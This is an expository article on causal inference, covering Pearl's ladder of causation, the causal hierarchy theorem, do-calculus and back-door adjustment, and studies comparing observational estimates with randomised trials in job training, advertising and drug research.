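In *The Book of Why* (2018), written for a general audience, Pearl and the science writer Dana Mackenzie call the three layers rungs on a "ladder of causation". *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2018) states that answering a question at one layer requires information from that layer or a higher one. For example, a shop's records can show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss, which is a layer 1 fact. They can't answer the layer 2 question of what would happen if the shop doubled its prices, because customers might not react as they did to earlier price rises. Pearl allows an exception if the shop exactly reproduces the market conditions under which the price once reached that level. An example of a layer 3 question is what Joe would earn if he had finished college, given his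 actual earnings and the fact that he left after two years.

Answers at a higher layer determine the answers at the layers below it. If we can work out what would have happened to each patient under each treatment, we can average those outcomes to get the effect of a policy. A model of interventions also gives us the ordinary associations when we leave the intervention out.

Pearl concluded that machine learning systems based only on associations can't reason about new actions, experiments or causal explanations, however much data they have. He argued that this holds whatever objective a system optimises, as long as the objective depends only on the observed data. He applied this to deep learning too, anticipating the objection that it does more than fit curves because its designers take steps to prevent overfitting.

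In the drug example, suppose the hospital uses its records to train a *predictor*, a model that estimates survival from treatment alone. With more records, the predictor's estimates get closer to 0.741 and 0.320, but no amount of data will bring them to 0.25 and 0.40. The estimates are correct as long as the doctors keep prescribing in the usual way, but they are a poor guide to whom to treat.

Pearl's claim limits what a system can conclude from one kind of data, but it does not rule out any kind of machine. Bareinboim and colleagues place supervised and unsupervised learning at layer 1 but reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the results, at layer 2. Pearl also sees a useful role for deep learning once researchers have used a causal model to work out which quantity to estimate. If the hospital's analysts know to compare patients with the same blood pressure, for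 example, a neural network may estimate survival in each group very well.

### Are there really three layers?

In his 2019 review of *The Book of Why* for the Boston Review, the philosopher Tim Maudlin accepts the do-operator and finds Pearl "on firm ground" about causation, although Bareinboim and colleagues cite him as a sceptic about whether layer 2 is meaningful. He objects that layers 2 and 3 are not separate. He imagines someone holding a Tiffany lamp over a stone floor while a fly buzzes around her head. She doesn't swat the fly, because she knows that the lamp would shatter if she let go. Having kept hold of it, she must also accept that it *would have* shattered if she had let go. Maudlin concludes that nobody can think causally without thinking counterfactually.

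Pearl replied in *On Tim Maudlin's Review of The Book of Why*, a 2019 post on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. He granted that we can describe an intervention with counterfactuals but denied that we have to. For averages over a population, he argued, we can erase arrows in a diagram and check the result with a randomised trial, without asking what would have happened to any individual. He added that the do-operator can't express some counterfactuals, such as whether a drug caused Joe's death.

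Maudlin is right about the lamp, but it is a special case. Her keeping hold of it gives no new evidence about how fragile it is, so abduction changes nothing and the earlier prediction still holds. In the drug example, a patient's death is evidence about her resistance, and the answer falls from 25% to about 2%. The two layers can therefore give different answers whenever what happened is evidence about the background.

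In *"The Book of Why" by Pearl and Mackenzie*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2019) doubts that the do-operator "makes sense as a general construct", for reasons he has discussed elsewhere. But he accepts that many thoughtful people find Pearl's approach valuable, and agrees with Pearl that statisticians often spend too much effort on getting answers from assumptions and too little on where the assumptions come from. He also points out that an arrow in a causal diagram shows that one variable affects another, but not by how much, and he thinks researchers need to know both.

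The drug example supports him on this last point. If 60% of patients were resistant instead of 25%, the causal diagram and all three equations would be the same, but 60% of patients would survive if everyone took the drug and 54% if no one did, so treating everyone would now save lives.

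## The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2020, states that perfect knowledge of layer 1 is never enough to answer every question at layer 2, and that perfect knowledge of layer 2 is almost never enough to answer every question at layer 3. In the drug example, a hospital that recorded only treatment and survival would have concluded that a harmful drug saved lives. Fuller records might have revealed the drug's true effect, but the theorem shows that they cannot be relied on to do so in general.

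### What it means for a layer to collapse

Suppose we know everything about a system at layer 1, meaning the exact probability of every combination of values of the modelled variables. Many structural causal models would produce those probabilities. If they all agreed about the effect of every intervention too, we could calculate the effects from any one of them, even though it would probably be the wrong model. Layer 2 would then *collapse* into layer 1.

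The general definition of collapse is relative to a model M, which we can think of as the true one. A layer collapses into a lower layer if every model with the same variables as M that matches M on everything in the lower layer also matches it on everything in the higher layer.

A layer of the hierarchy can collapse into the one below it. Suppose a coin toss sets X, and Y copies X. An experimenter finds that Y is always 1 after she sets X to 1 and always 0 after she sets X to 0. She therefore knows both potential outcomes in every case, so layer 3 collapses into layer 2. Layer 2 does not collapse into layer 1, because someone who only watches the system sees that X and Y always match but can't tell whether Y copies X, X copies Y, or both copy something else.

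The theorem covers models without causal loops that have finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values. It treats models that agree on all three layers as the same model, so a finite list of numbers between 0 and 1 describes each model as a point in a space. The models in which any collapse occurs have *measure zero* in this space, meaning they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area on a page. If a model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the space, the probability that it has a collapse is zero.

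In every exception, layer 3 collapses into layer 2. Layer 2 never collapses into layer 1 in a model with at least two variables.

### Two coins

Bareinboim and colleagues give a small example in which X is whether a patient gets a treatment and Y is whether the patient recovers. The background variables are two fair coins, U<sub>1</sub> and U<sub>2</sub>, which land on 0 or 1. In one model, each coin controls one variable:

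X ← U<sub>1</sub>

Y ← U<sub>2</sub>

In the other, treatment depends on whether the coins match:

X ← 1 if U<sub>1</sub> = U<sub>2</sub>; otherwise 0

Y ← 1 if U<sub>1</sub> = 1, or if X = 1, U<sub>1</sub> = 0 and U<sub>2</sub> = 1; otherwise 0

The second way for Y to equal 1 can occur only if someone intervenes, because without an intervention X is 0 whenever the coins differ.

| Coins | Separate coins: X, Y | Y after setting X to 1 | Matching coins: X, Y | Y after setting X to 1 |
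|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

In both models, each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery occurs in a quarter of patients, so the records are identical. They show no association, since half of the treated patients recover and so do half of the untreated patients. But P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/2 in the first model and 3/4 in the second. If nobody got the treatment, half the patients would recover in either model, so the treatment has no effect in the first model and raises the recovery rate by 25 percentage points in the second. In the second model, it would help only the patients whose coins land 0, 1, and those patients never get it.

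In this example, the lack of a correlation does not rule out causation. A trial that assigned the treatment by flipping a third coin would soon distinguish the two models. Recording the original coin flips would also distinguish them, but the theorem would then apply to the longer list of variables, and some new rival model would fit the expanded data.

### Why there is always a rival

The proof that layer 2 never collapses into layer 1 shows how to build a rival to any model in which at least one variable affects another. The background values determine all the modelled variables, so we can rewrite every equation in terms of the background values alone. In the drug example, we replace "treatment" in the survival equation with the rule doctors use to decide on treatment. Every patient then has the same blood pressure, treatment and outcome as before, so even complete records look the same,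 but the treatment no longer affects anything. In the rival model, 44.2% of patients survive whether an official gives the drug to everyone or to no one. In the original model, 25% survive if everyone gets the drug and 40% if no one does.

If no variable affects another in the true model, as with the separate coins, the rival model must include an effect that doesn't show up in the records. The matching-coins model includes such an effect.

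For layers 2 and 3, the proof changes the mix of patients slightly. It removes a small number who would survive with or without a treatment and an equal number who would die either way. In their place, it puts equal numbers of patients whom the treatment would save and patients whom it would kill. This changes neither the survival rate if everyone gets the treatment nor the rate if no one does, so no trial can detect it. But it does change how many patients the treatment would have saved. Such a change is possible in almost any model in which chance plays a role.

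Cartwright's 1979 claim about two worlds with the same associations but different causal laws was broader than the theorem in one way, because it covered all the factors in the world, while the theorem covers only the variables in the model. She allowed for occasional exceptions, but the theorem allows none at layer 2, because a rival model can contain unobserved factors that affect several variables at once. If we could rule out such factors in the two-coin example, the lack of an association would show that the treatment has no effect on the recovery rate.

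### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about whole layers, so it doesn't rule out answering some questions at a higher layer with data from a lower one. Even the hospital's thin records limit what could happen if everyone took the drug. Out of 10,000 patients, 2,150 took the drug and survived, and they would also survive if everyone took it. Another 750 took it and died, and they would still die. Survival under universal treatment must therefore lie between 21.5% and 92.5% in any structural causal model that fits the records. Survival without the drug must likewise lie between 22.7% and 51.7%. An official can reject the claim that the drug would save everyone, but she can't tell whether it would save more people than it killed.

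Similarly, experiments can answer some layer 3 questions. Yang and Bareinboim, in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, give the example of how one diet would affect people who would naturally follow another. An experimenter can find out which diet each person was about to choose and then assign diets at random.

The theorem also doesn't forbid inference from records combined with assumptions. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, and point out that much of the field studies which assumptions are enough. In the drug example, the causal diagram excludes the rival in which the drug does nothing, because that rival needs an unobserved factor that affects both prescribing and survival. The records can't confirm the diagram, since the rival fits them equally well. Yang and Bareinboim add that the assumptions must match the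 question. A diagram that encodes only independences is too weak to predict an intervention, and one that encodes counterfactual constraints assumes more than the prediction requires.

The theorem also presupposes that some structural causal model generates the data. Bareinboim and colleagues call it "theory-neutral" because it assumes little beyond an order in which the equations run. That label seems generous, because the theorem also assumes that surgery describes a possible action, which Cartwright disputes for many real systems. But her objection doesn't make observational records more informative, since an observer has more to find out about an action that would change several mechanisms at once. The layers may not depend on structural equations. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) notes that most discussions of the layers use structural causal models,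 and sorts causal quantities by potential outcomes instead.

Finally, nobody draws real systems at random from a space of models. Engineers try to build devices whose output depends reliably on their input, such as light switches, and a perfectly reliable switch is one of the exceptions. Whether a set of models has measure zero also depends on the measure used, and a critic can question that choice. This objection affects only the claim about layers 2 and 3, because the claim about layers 1 and 2 has no exceptions and so needs no measure.

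### A version based on what tests can verify

Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, use topology to avoid choosing a measure. They prove that the cases in which layer 3 collapses into layer 2 form a *meager* set, which is a union of countably many *nowhere dense* sets. A set is nowhere dense if every open region of the space contains a smaller open region that contains no points of the set. Their proof also covers models with infinitely many variables, and holds even if we know the order in which the variables occur.

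This version still depends on a choice of what counts as near. The choice used here has a practical meaning, because its open sets correspond to the hypotheses that statistical tests can verify. To verify a hypothesis in this sense, a researcher needs a series of tests on larger and larger samples. The probability of accepting the hypothesis must approach 1 if it is true, and must stay below a fixed bound at every sample size if it is false. For example, researchers can verify that two variables are dependent.

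A meager set contains no open region in this topology, so nobody can verify that a collapse has occurred, not even an idealised researcher who can run every conceivable experiment as often as she likes. However many times Y copies X in the earlier device, the results are compatible with a device that fails once in a billion trials, and in that device layer 3 does not collapse. Ibeling and Icard conclude that if an assumption is strong enough to permit every counterfactual inference from observations and experiments, then observations and experiments cannot verify it. Background knowledge may still give someone good reason to accept such an assumption.

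### Why larger neural networks don't escape

Neural networks can approximate practically any function, but *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that a network large enough to represent the true model cannot necessarily learn it from records. The paper defines a *neural causal model* as a structural causal model whose equations are neural networks and whose background variables are random numbers between 0 and 1. For any structural causal model with finitely many discrete variables and no loops, some neural causal model matches it exactly at all three layers.

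Yet they also prove that the hierarchy theorem still holds for these models. Training on records fits a network to layer 1, and neural versions of both coin models can match that layer perfectly. A larger network or more records would not distinguish between them. Even if training happened to produce the right model, no one could tell from the records that it had.

Xia and colleagues then build a causal diagram, which the researcher still has to supply, into the networks to exclude models that conflict with it. Their algorithm determines whether the remaining models agree about an effect and, if they do, estimates it.

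### How much information is missing

The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap between layers. *The Causal Description Gap* (Emadi, 2026) measures it in bits, as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs all the answers at the higher layer given the answers at the lower one.

One of the constructions works like a set of lamps that are always all on or all off, with equal probability. A coin controls one lamp, and each of the others copies another lamp, with no loops. Three lamps allow nine possible wirings, and ten allow a billion. Records of which lamps are on are the same for every wiring, and a very short program can describe them. But if someone switches one lamp off by hand, the lamps that copy it directly or indirectly also go dark, while the rest are unaffected. Predicting the effects of all such interventions on ten lamps requires about 30 more bits, enough to identify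 one wiring among a billion.

In general, the gap for n lamps is about n log n bits. A second construction makes the gap grow with the square of the number of variables. Suppose there is a master switch, ten relays that copy it, and ten lamps. Each lamp is on only if the master switch and all the relays connected to that lamp are on. There are 100 possible connections, so specifying the effects of interventions takes about 100 bits. If the connections were chosen at random, a learner with unlimited records would have at most one chance in 2<sup>100</sup> of correctly predicting the effects of every intervention. Ten experiments, each switching off one relay, would reveal every connection, and no strategy is guaranteed to find them all in fewer. Emadi assumes that each experiment reveals the exact probabilities, so a single experiment could involve many trials.

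These systems are artificial, and their records are unusually uninformative because the variables never differ from one another. Real records usually contain more variation, so the figures are worst cases. Emadi also calculates how much various assumptions shrink the gap. Only a fixed number of bits is missing, however many variables there are, if the background factors are independent, every combination of values sometimes occurs, and the causal diagram is known. If the diagram is unknown, the gap can still be about n log n bits, even assuming faithfulness (that the data show no independences except those the diagram implies). With unobserved confounders, the gap can grow in proportion to the number of variables even when the diagram is known.

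### Certifying that the remaining models agree

A decision-maker may not need to find the true model if all the models that fit the data agree about the actions she is considering. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for reaching such agreement. The procedure takes a set of candidate models that fit the observations and searches for a permitted intervention about which they disagree. The researcher carries out that intervention on the real system and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. She repeats these steps until the remaining candidates agree about every permitted intervention up to a chosen cost.

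If the true model was among the original candidates, all those that remain now predict those interventions correctly, including any that nobody has tried. Records alone can't provide this guarantee. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that however many records a learner has, without interventions its worst-case error rate is at least half the largest disagreement between any two candidates. Finding the cheapest intervention that separates two candidates can be computationally hard, but it is manageable if each intervention changes only a few variables.

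They tested the procedure on classifiers for images of three handwritten digits, in which the ink colour varied with the digit's size. Networks trained on 60,000 examples made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' predictions differed from the labels based on its shape 26% of the time, the same rate as labels based only on colour. Measuring accuracy on new data from the same source, the usual test of a predictor, had not revealed this problem.

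The procedure needed an average of 13.6 edits per image to certify what a network was responding to. The researchers checked each certificate against every permitted edit, and it held whenever the network's true structure was among the candidates. When it wasn't, the procedure could issue a worthless certificate without warning. This happened with networks that bypassed an internal unit that all the candidates relied on. Twenty more random interventions exposed 69% of the worthless certificates.

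The procedure also relies on intervening repeatedly on the same case. A researcher can edit one image many times and show every version to the same network, but she can't do the same with a patient.

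## Inferring effects from observational data with causal assumptions

An official who has only hospital records can use causal assumptions, instead of repeated experiments, to rule out some rival models. *Identification* means showing that we can compute a causal quantity from the available data, given stated causal assumptions. *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2008) defines a quantity as identifiable if all the models that satisfy the assumptions and match the data agree on its value.

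### What a causal diagram assumes

The assumptions usually take the form of a causal diagram with one point for each modelled variable. An arrow runs from one variable to another if the first appears in the second's equation. A dashed two-headed arrow joins two variables that share an unobserved cause.

The diagram for the drug example has an arrow from hypertension to treatment and another from treatment to survival. A dashed arrow joins hypertension and survival, because resistance, which nobody records, affects both. Drawing the diagram takes much less knowledge than writing the equations. The official needs to know that doctors look at blood pressure when they prescribe, but she doesn't need to know how often they prescribe or how well the drug works.

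Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a diagram's assumptions lie in the arrows it leaves out, since an arrow only allows for a direct effect, while a missing arrow rules one out. The most important omission here is a dashed arrow between treatment and survival, which amounts to claiming that, apart from hypertension, nothing that influences the doctors' choices also influences survival except through the treatment. If doctors also avoided giving the drug to patients who looked frail, and never recorded the frailty, the claim would be false and no one could tell from the records.

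### Which paths carry an association

A path is any series of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Whether a path carries an association depends on the variables along it and on which of them we hold fixed. Holding a variable fixed means comparing only cases that have the same value of that variable.

If smoking damages the heart by raising blood pressure, the path from smoking through blood pressure to heart disease carries an association until we hold blood pressure fixed. Likewise, the path from the barometer needle back to air pressure and on to the storm carries an association until we block it by holding air pressure fixed.

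Holding a variable fixed can create an association between its causes. A variable with two arrows pointing into it is called a *collider*, and the sum of two independent dice is an example. Someone who knows that the sum is 7 and sees a 3 on one die also knows that the other shows a 4. Researchers can create such an association by accident. If either of two diseases can put a person in hospital, the diseases may be associated among hospital patients even though they are independent in the population.

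A set of variables blocks a path if it includes a variable on the path that is not a collider, or if the path contains a collider and the set includes neither that collider nor anything it affects. If the set blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given the set, whatever the equations are.

### The back-door criterion

Confounding reaches the outcome along *back-door paths*, which are paths between treatment and outcome that begin with an arrow into the treatment. A set of variables Z satisfies the *back-door criterion* if it blocks every back-door path and contains nothing that the treatment affects. The effect is then identifiable:

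P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | x, z) P(z).

To use the formula, we find how often the outcome occurs among people with treatment x in each group z. We then average these rates, weighting each group by its share of the whole population.

The drug example has one back-door path, which runs from treatment back to hypertension, then to resistance, and on to survival. Hypertension blocks it and is not an effect of the drug, so it satisfies the criterion. The hospital needs only these figures from its records:

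| | Share of all patients | Survival if treated | Survival if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 0.2375 | 1 | 0.70 |
| No hypertension | 0.7625 | 0.0164 | 0.3066 |

The formula gives a survival rate of 0.2375 × 1 + 0.7625 × 0.0164 = 0.25 for treating everyone and 0.2375 × 0.70 + 0.7625 × 0.3066 = 0.40 for treating no one. These match the true values calculated earlier from the full equations. The misleading survival rates of 0.741 and 0.320 average the same four survival rates with different weights, because 74% of treated patients have hypertension and only 3% of untreated patients do.

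Sood and Shah (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding*, derive the formula by working out what surgery changes. The probability of any combination of z, x and y in the records is P(z) P(x | z) P(y | x, z), where the middle factor is the doctors' prescribing rule. Setting the treatment to x replaces that factor with 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Summing over z then gives the formula. In their example, the type of diabetes affects both a patient's dose of insulin and her response to it. If nobody had recorded the type, the formula would still be true, but nobody could use it without further assumptions.

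Cartwright's 1979 formula for effective strategies has the same form and weights, but it holds fixed all the other causes of the outcome, which here would include resistance. Holding hypertension fixed is enough to block the path, even though hypertension affects survival only through the doctors' choice of treatment. This is an advantage because doctors can measure blood pressure but can't see resistance. Cartwright's slogan still applies, because the official learns from the diagram, not the records, that holding hypertension fixed is enough.

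Adjusting for more variables doesn't always help. Adjusting for a collider can open a path, and adjusting for something the drug changes can hide part of its effect. Each group must also contain both treated and untreated patients, a condition called *overlap*. If doctors had prescribed the drug to every patient with hypertension, the records would contain no data on how such patients do without it.

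Two further assumptions don't appear in the diagram. The first, which Wang and colleagues call *consistency*, is that a person who receives a treatment has the outcome she would have had if someone had assigned it to her. This requires the treatment to be well defined, and obesity is a standard example of one that isn't. The second is that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which fails for vaccines against infectious diseases.

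### The rules of do-calculus

In 1995, Pearl published three rules, together called *do-calculus*, for turning an expression that contains the do-operator into one that does not. Each rule permits a change if X and W block every path between Y and Z after we delete some arrows from the diagram. X is what we have already set, W is what we have observed, and Z is what the rule concerns. Each can be a set of variables.

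Rule 1 lets us drop an observation that makes no difference:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

This holds if X and W block every path between Y and Z once we delete the arrows into X.

Rule 2 lets us treat an action as an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

This holds if X and W block every path between Y and Z once we delete the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z. Deleting the arrows out of Z leaves only the back-door paths from Z.

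Rule 3 lets us drop an action that has no effect:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

This holds if X and W block every path between Y and Z after we delete all arrows into X, and then all arrows into the members of Z that don't affect anything in W in the remaining graph.

In the drug example, we start by splitting patients by hypertension:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

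The drug doesn't affect hypertension, so rule 3 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z). Among patients with the same blood pressure, no back-door path is open, so rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z). The result is the back-door formula.

The rules are *complete*, meaning that if an effect is identifiable from the diagram and the available probabilities, some sequence of them will produce a formula for it. Shpitser and Pearl give an algorithm that finds the formula when there is one and describe the diagrams for which there is none. Huang and Valtorta independently proved some of the same results.

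The simplest failure occurs when a treatment affects an outcome and also shares an unobserved cause with it. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models with this diagram and identical records. Half the people take the treatment, and a quarter of those recover. In one model, everyone who avoids the treatment would recover if made to take it, while in the other only a quarter would. If everyone were treated, 62.5% of people would therefore recover in the first model and 25% in the second, and we can't determine from the diagram and records which model is right.

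When the diagram alone doesn't identify an effect, researchers can add assumptions about the shape of the equations, for example that a treatment changes everyone's outcome by the same amount. Such assumptions sometimes identify the effect, but the answer is then only as reliable as the assumptions.

### Getting around a hidden confounder

Some effects are identifiable even when nobody has recorded the confounder. Shpitser and Pearl mention two explanations for an association between smoking and lung cancer: smoking may cause cancer, or a gene may incline people to smoke and also give them cancer. Suppose both are partly true and nobody has tested for the gene, but researchers can measure tar in the lungs. Suppose also that smoking causes cancer only through tar, and that the gene affects tar only by making people more likely to smoke. The figures below are invented and describe a population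 in which half the people smoke.

| | Share with tar | Cancer, with tar | Cancer, without tar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 90% | 31% | 21% |
| Non-smokers | 10% | 19% | 9% |

Overall, 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer. Some of that difference comes from the gene, so we work out the effect in two parts.

Nothing confounds smoking and tar, so smoking raises the share of people with tar from 10% to 90%. Tar and cancer are connected by a back-door path through smoking and the gene, but adjusting for smoking blocks it. Averaging over smokers and non-smokers gives a cancer rate of 25% if everyone had tar and 15% if no one did. If everyone smoked, the rate would be 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 15% = 24%, and if no one smoked, it would be 0.1 × 25% + 0.9 × 15% = 16%. Smoking therefore raises the rate by 8 percentage points, less than the 20-point difference in the raw data.

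This is the *front-door* formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(z | x) Σ<sub>x′</sub> P(y | z, x′) P(x′).

The calculation needs strong assumptions. It would give the wrong answer if smoking also caused cancer without leaving tar, or if the gene made lungs retain more tar.

Bareinboim and colleagues describe another diagram, in which neither criterion works. W affects Z, Z affects X, and X affects Y, while one hidden factor affects both W and X and another affects both W and Y. If we adjust for nothing, the path from X back through Z and W to Y stays open. But W is also a collider between the hidden factors, so adjusting for W, or for its effect Z, opens a second path. Pearl recalled trying all his favourite shortcuts on this problem without success, until Bareinboim suggested using do-calculus. The rules give

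P(y | do(x)) = Σ<sub>w</sub> P(y, x | z, w) P(w) / Σ<sub>w</sub> P(x | z, w) P(w).

### Learning the diagram from data

So far the diagram has come from someone's knowledge of the subject. *Causal discovery* is the attempt to learn the diagram from data, mainly by checking which variables are independent of each other.

Observational data on two variables are usually not enough to determine which one causes the other. Sood and Shah point out that if someone is more likely to see a doctor after being sick, a diagram in which visits cause sickness fits the records as well as one in which sickness causes visits.

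A third variable may not help either. Suppose three people pass a yes-or-no message along a line, and each listener mishears it 10% of the time. The first person's version and the third's are independent given the second's, whichever end the message started from. Bareinboim and colleagues use two models of this form to show that identical data can be consistent with different effects. If the message travels from first to third, making the first person say yes results in the third having a yes 82% of the time. If it travels the other way, the third has a yes 50% of the time.

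Colliders are more informative. If two variables are independent but become associated when we hold a third fixed, as with the dice and their sum, the third can't be their common cause or a link in a chain between them. Discovery methods use such patterns to work out the direction of some arrows. They often leave several diagrams that imply the same independences, and the effect of interest may differ between them.

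Inferring arrows from independences also requires assumptions, and philosophers have objected to the two main ones. The causal Markov condition is the assumption that a variable is independent of everything except its effects, given its direct causes. Faithfulness is the assumption that the only independences are those the diagram implies. The earlier model with the matching coins violates faithfulness, because a hidden factor exactly offsets the treatment's benefit in the records. A researcher using a discovery method that relies on faithfulness would conclude that the treatment has no effect.

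Effects cancel exactly only by coincidence or deliberate design, but in a limited sample an effect that nearly cancels can look the same as no effect. Assuming faithfulness therefore means accepting a causal premise about how the data arose, so Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out" applies to causal discovery too.

### Job training

Researchers can sometimes check their assumptions by estimating an effect without randomisation and comparing the estimate with the result of a randomised trial. The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison in 1986. Imbens and Xu (2024) describe the study and reanalyse its data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*.

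The National Supported Work programme gave up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former prisoners, former drug addicts and women on welfare. About 6,600 people took part in a randomised evaluation. LaLonde worked with a smaller sample, in which the training raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. He then replaced the trial's control group with people from two national surveys and tried to recover those figures using the statistical methods of the time.

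LaLonde mostly failed: his estimates varied widely and were often large and negative, which would have meant that training made people poorer. Tests of how well the models fitted the data gave little help in choosing among them. He warned that existing evaluations "may contain large and unknown biases".

The men in the surveys were a poor match for the trainees. In 1975, before the programme, they earned about $14,000 on average in one survey and $19,000 in the other, compared with $3,000 for the men in the trial. More than 70% of the men in the surveys were married, compared with 17% of the trainees.

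In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results from the same surveys. They used only the men in the trial whose 1974 earnings were known, for whom the experimental estimate was $1,794. They compared the trainees in this group with survey members who had similar *propensity scores*, and their estimates came close to the experimental one. A propensity score is the probability that someone with given characteristics receives the treatment. If the recorded characteristics are enough to remove confounding, comparing people with the same score is enough too, so researchers don't have to match on every characteristic at once.

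Imbens and Xu applied ten methods to these data, some based on machine learning. With the first survey, the raw difference in earnings was −$8,497, but every method that adjusted for background gave a positive effect. When they dropped people who had no close counterpart in the other group, the estimates clustered around $1,911, the experimental figure for the remaining trainees. With the second survey, the experimental figure after the same procedure was $306. The adjusted estimates were all negative, but too imprecise for the difference to be statistically significant. For LaLonde's original sample of men, the modern methods mostly gave similar estimates, but these differed from the trial result.

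They also ran a *placebo test*, which looks for an effect where there can't be one. Training that began after 1975 could not have changed earnings in 1975. The experimental data showed almost no effect, but with either survey every method gave a large negative estimate. The survey members evidently differed from the trainees in ways that the remaining characteristics didn't capture. This suggests that the success with the first survey was partly luck. All ten methods rely on the same assumption about confounding, so their similar answers are no evidence that the assumption holds. A researcher without the trial might still have taken the agreement as evidence that the answers were right.

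The estimates for trainees with particular characteristics also had larger errors than the average estimate. The experimental estimates for these trainees ranged from −$236 to $3,817, while those based on the first survey ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 before the researchers improved the overlap.

Imbens and Xu contrast this with a study of lottery players in Massachusetts, which compared winners of different amounts. The study had data on earnings for the six years before each win, and it passed the placebo tests easily. Earlier earnings probably reflect many of the reasons people's later earnings differ, and chance largely determined how much each person won.

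### Facebook advertising

More data about each person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) tried to use the kind of data that advertising platforms normally log to recover the results of 663 large randomised experiments on the effects of Facebook advertising campaigns. They used propensity score matching and a machine learning method. Despite detailed information about users, they could not reliably estimate a campaign's effect.

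The difficulty is that Facebook's systems choose adverts for each user through a complex, changing process, and an analyst has to correct for that selection. The choice of advert may depend on factors that also predict what the user will buy, and the analyst needs a record of those factors to block the paths they create in a causal diagram. The drug example was easier because the hospital's doctors looked only at blood pressure when deciding whom to treat.

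### Copying drug trials with insurance records

The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested whether insurance claims records could reproduce the results of drug trials. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) reports results for 32 trials, which the team chose because the records seemed good enough to emulate them. For each trial, the researchers searched three American databases for patients who met its entry rules and had just started one of the drugs it compared. They matched patients using propensity scores based on more than 100 characteristics, and registered each plan publicly before analysing the outcomes.

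The results are mostly *hazard ratios*, meaning the rate of an outcome among people on one drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, the ratio was 0.87, so the drug reduced the rate of heart attacks and similar events by 13%. In the insurance records, the ratio was 0.57 before matching and 0.82 after it, so matching removed most of the error.

Across all the trials, the correlation between the two sets of results was 0.82, and 66% of the estimates from the records fell within the corresponding trial's 95% confidence interval. Agreement depended strongly on how closely the researchers could copy the trial. In the 16 closest copies, the correlation was 0.93 and 88% of estimates fell within the interval, compared with 0.53 and 50% in the other 16. The team drew this distinction after seeing the results, so this comparison is weaker evidence than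 the overall figures.

Some of the failures seem to be due to confounding. Three trials compared a newer diabetes drug with a placebo, which nobody prescribes in ordinary practice. In place of a placebo group, the researchers used records of patients on a much cheaper class of drugs, and expected those patients to be poorer in ways the records didn't capture. In one of these trials, SAVOR-TIMI, the drug made no difference to heart problems (a ratio of 1.00), but in the records it appeared to reduce them (0.81).

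Other failures arose because the trial and the records measured different effects. In IMPACT, a trial for chronic lung disease, the ratio was 0.85, but the records gave 1.13, which would mean the treatment was harmful. Patients had to stop their usual maintenance treatment when the trial began, and stopping can temporarily worsen the disease. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of starting the new treatment and stopping the old one. Three of the project's four largest disagreements came from trials with this feature. In such cases, the records could provide a fair estimate of the effect a doctor would want to know, but comparing them with the trial can't establish that.

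Copying a trial closely does not guarantee the same result either. The copy of ONTARGET, a trial of drugs for high blood pressure, was among the closest, but the ratio was 0.83 in the records and 1.01 in the trial.

The researchers also checked outcomes for which they already knew roughly what to expect, much as in a placebo test. They found the expected result in the records for 83% of them. But five of the six emulations that failed such a check still agreed well with their trials, so these checks can raise false alarms.

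### What goes with agreement

*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) combined 106 such comparisons from 49 studies, most of them about drugs. The correlation between the emulations' estimates and the trials' results was 0.58, lower than in RCT-DUPLICATE, probably because the studies covered more kinds of treatment and data. It was 0.83 among the 62 emulations that most closely copied their trials. On average, the estimates were neither too high nor too low, but only 59% were within 20% of the trial's figure, so an official who relied on a single estimate could still be badly misled.

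Observational results agreed less with trial results when a drug took time to work, since patients in ordinary care often stop taking it sooner than patients in trials. There was some sign that agreement was also worse when the records captured the outcome poorly or covered different people from those in the trial. In one database of American veterans, 98.8% of the patients were men, against 66% in the trial, and the results disagreed. Even a perfect estimate for the veterans might have differed from the trial's.

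Heyard and colleagues, in *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, reanalysed 29 of the RCT-DUPLICATE comparisons. According to Wang, Tang and colleagues, three features accounted for much of the disagreement: delayed effects, stopping earlier treatment, and starting treatment in hospital, where claims records don't show which drugs patients receive. In the larger review, a model with similar features explained only about a tenth of the variation. Differences in design clearly matter, but a good deal of the disagreement remains unexplained and may come from confounding, chance or errors in the records.

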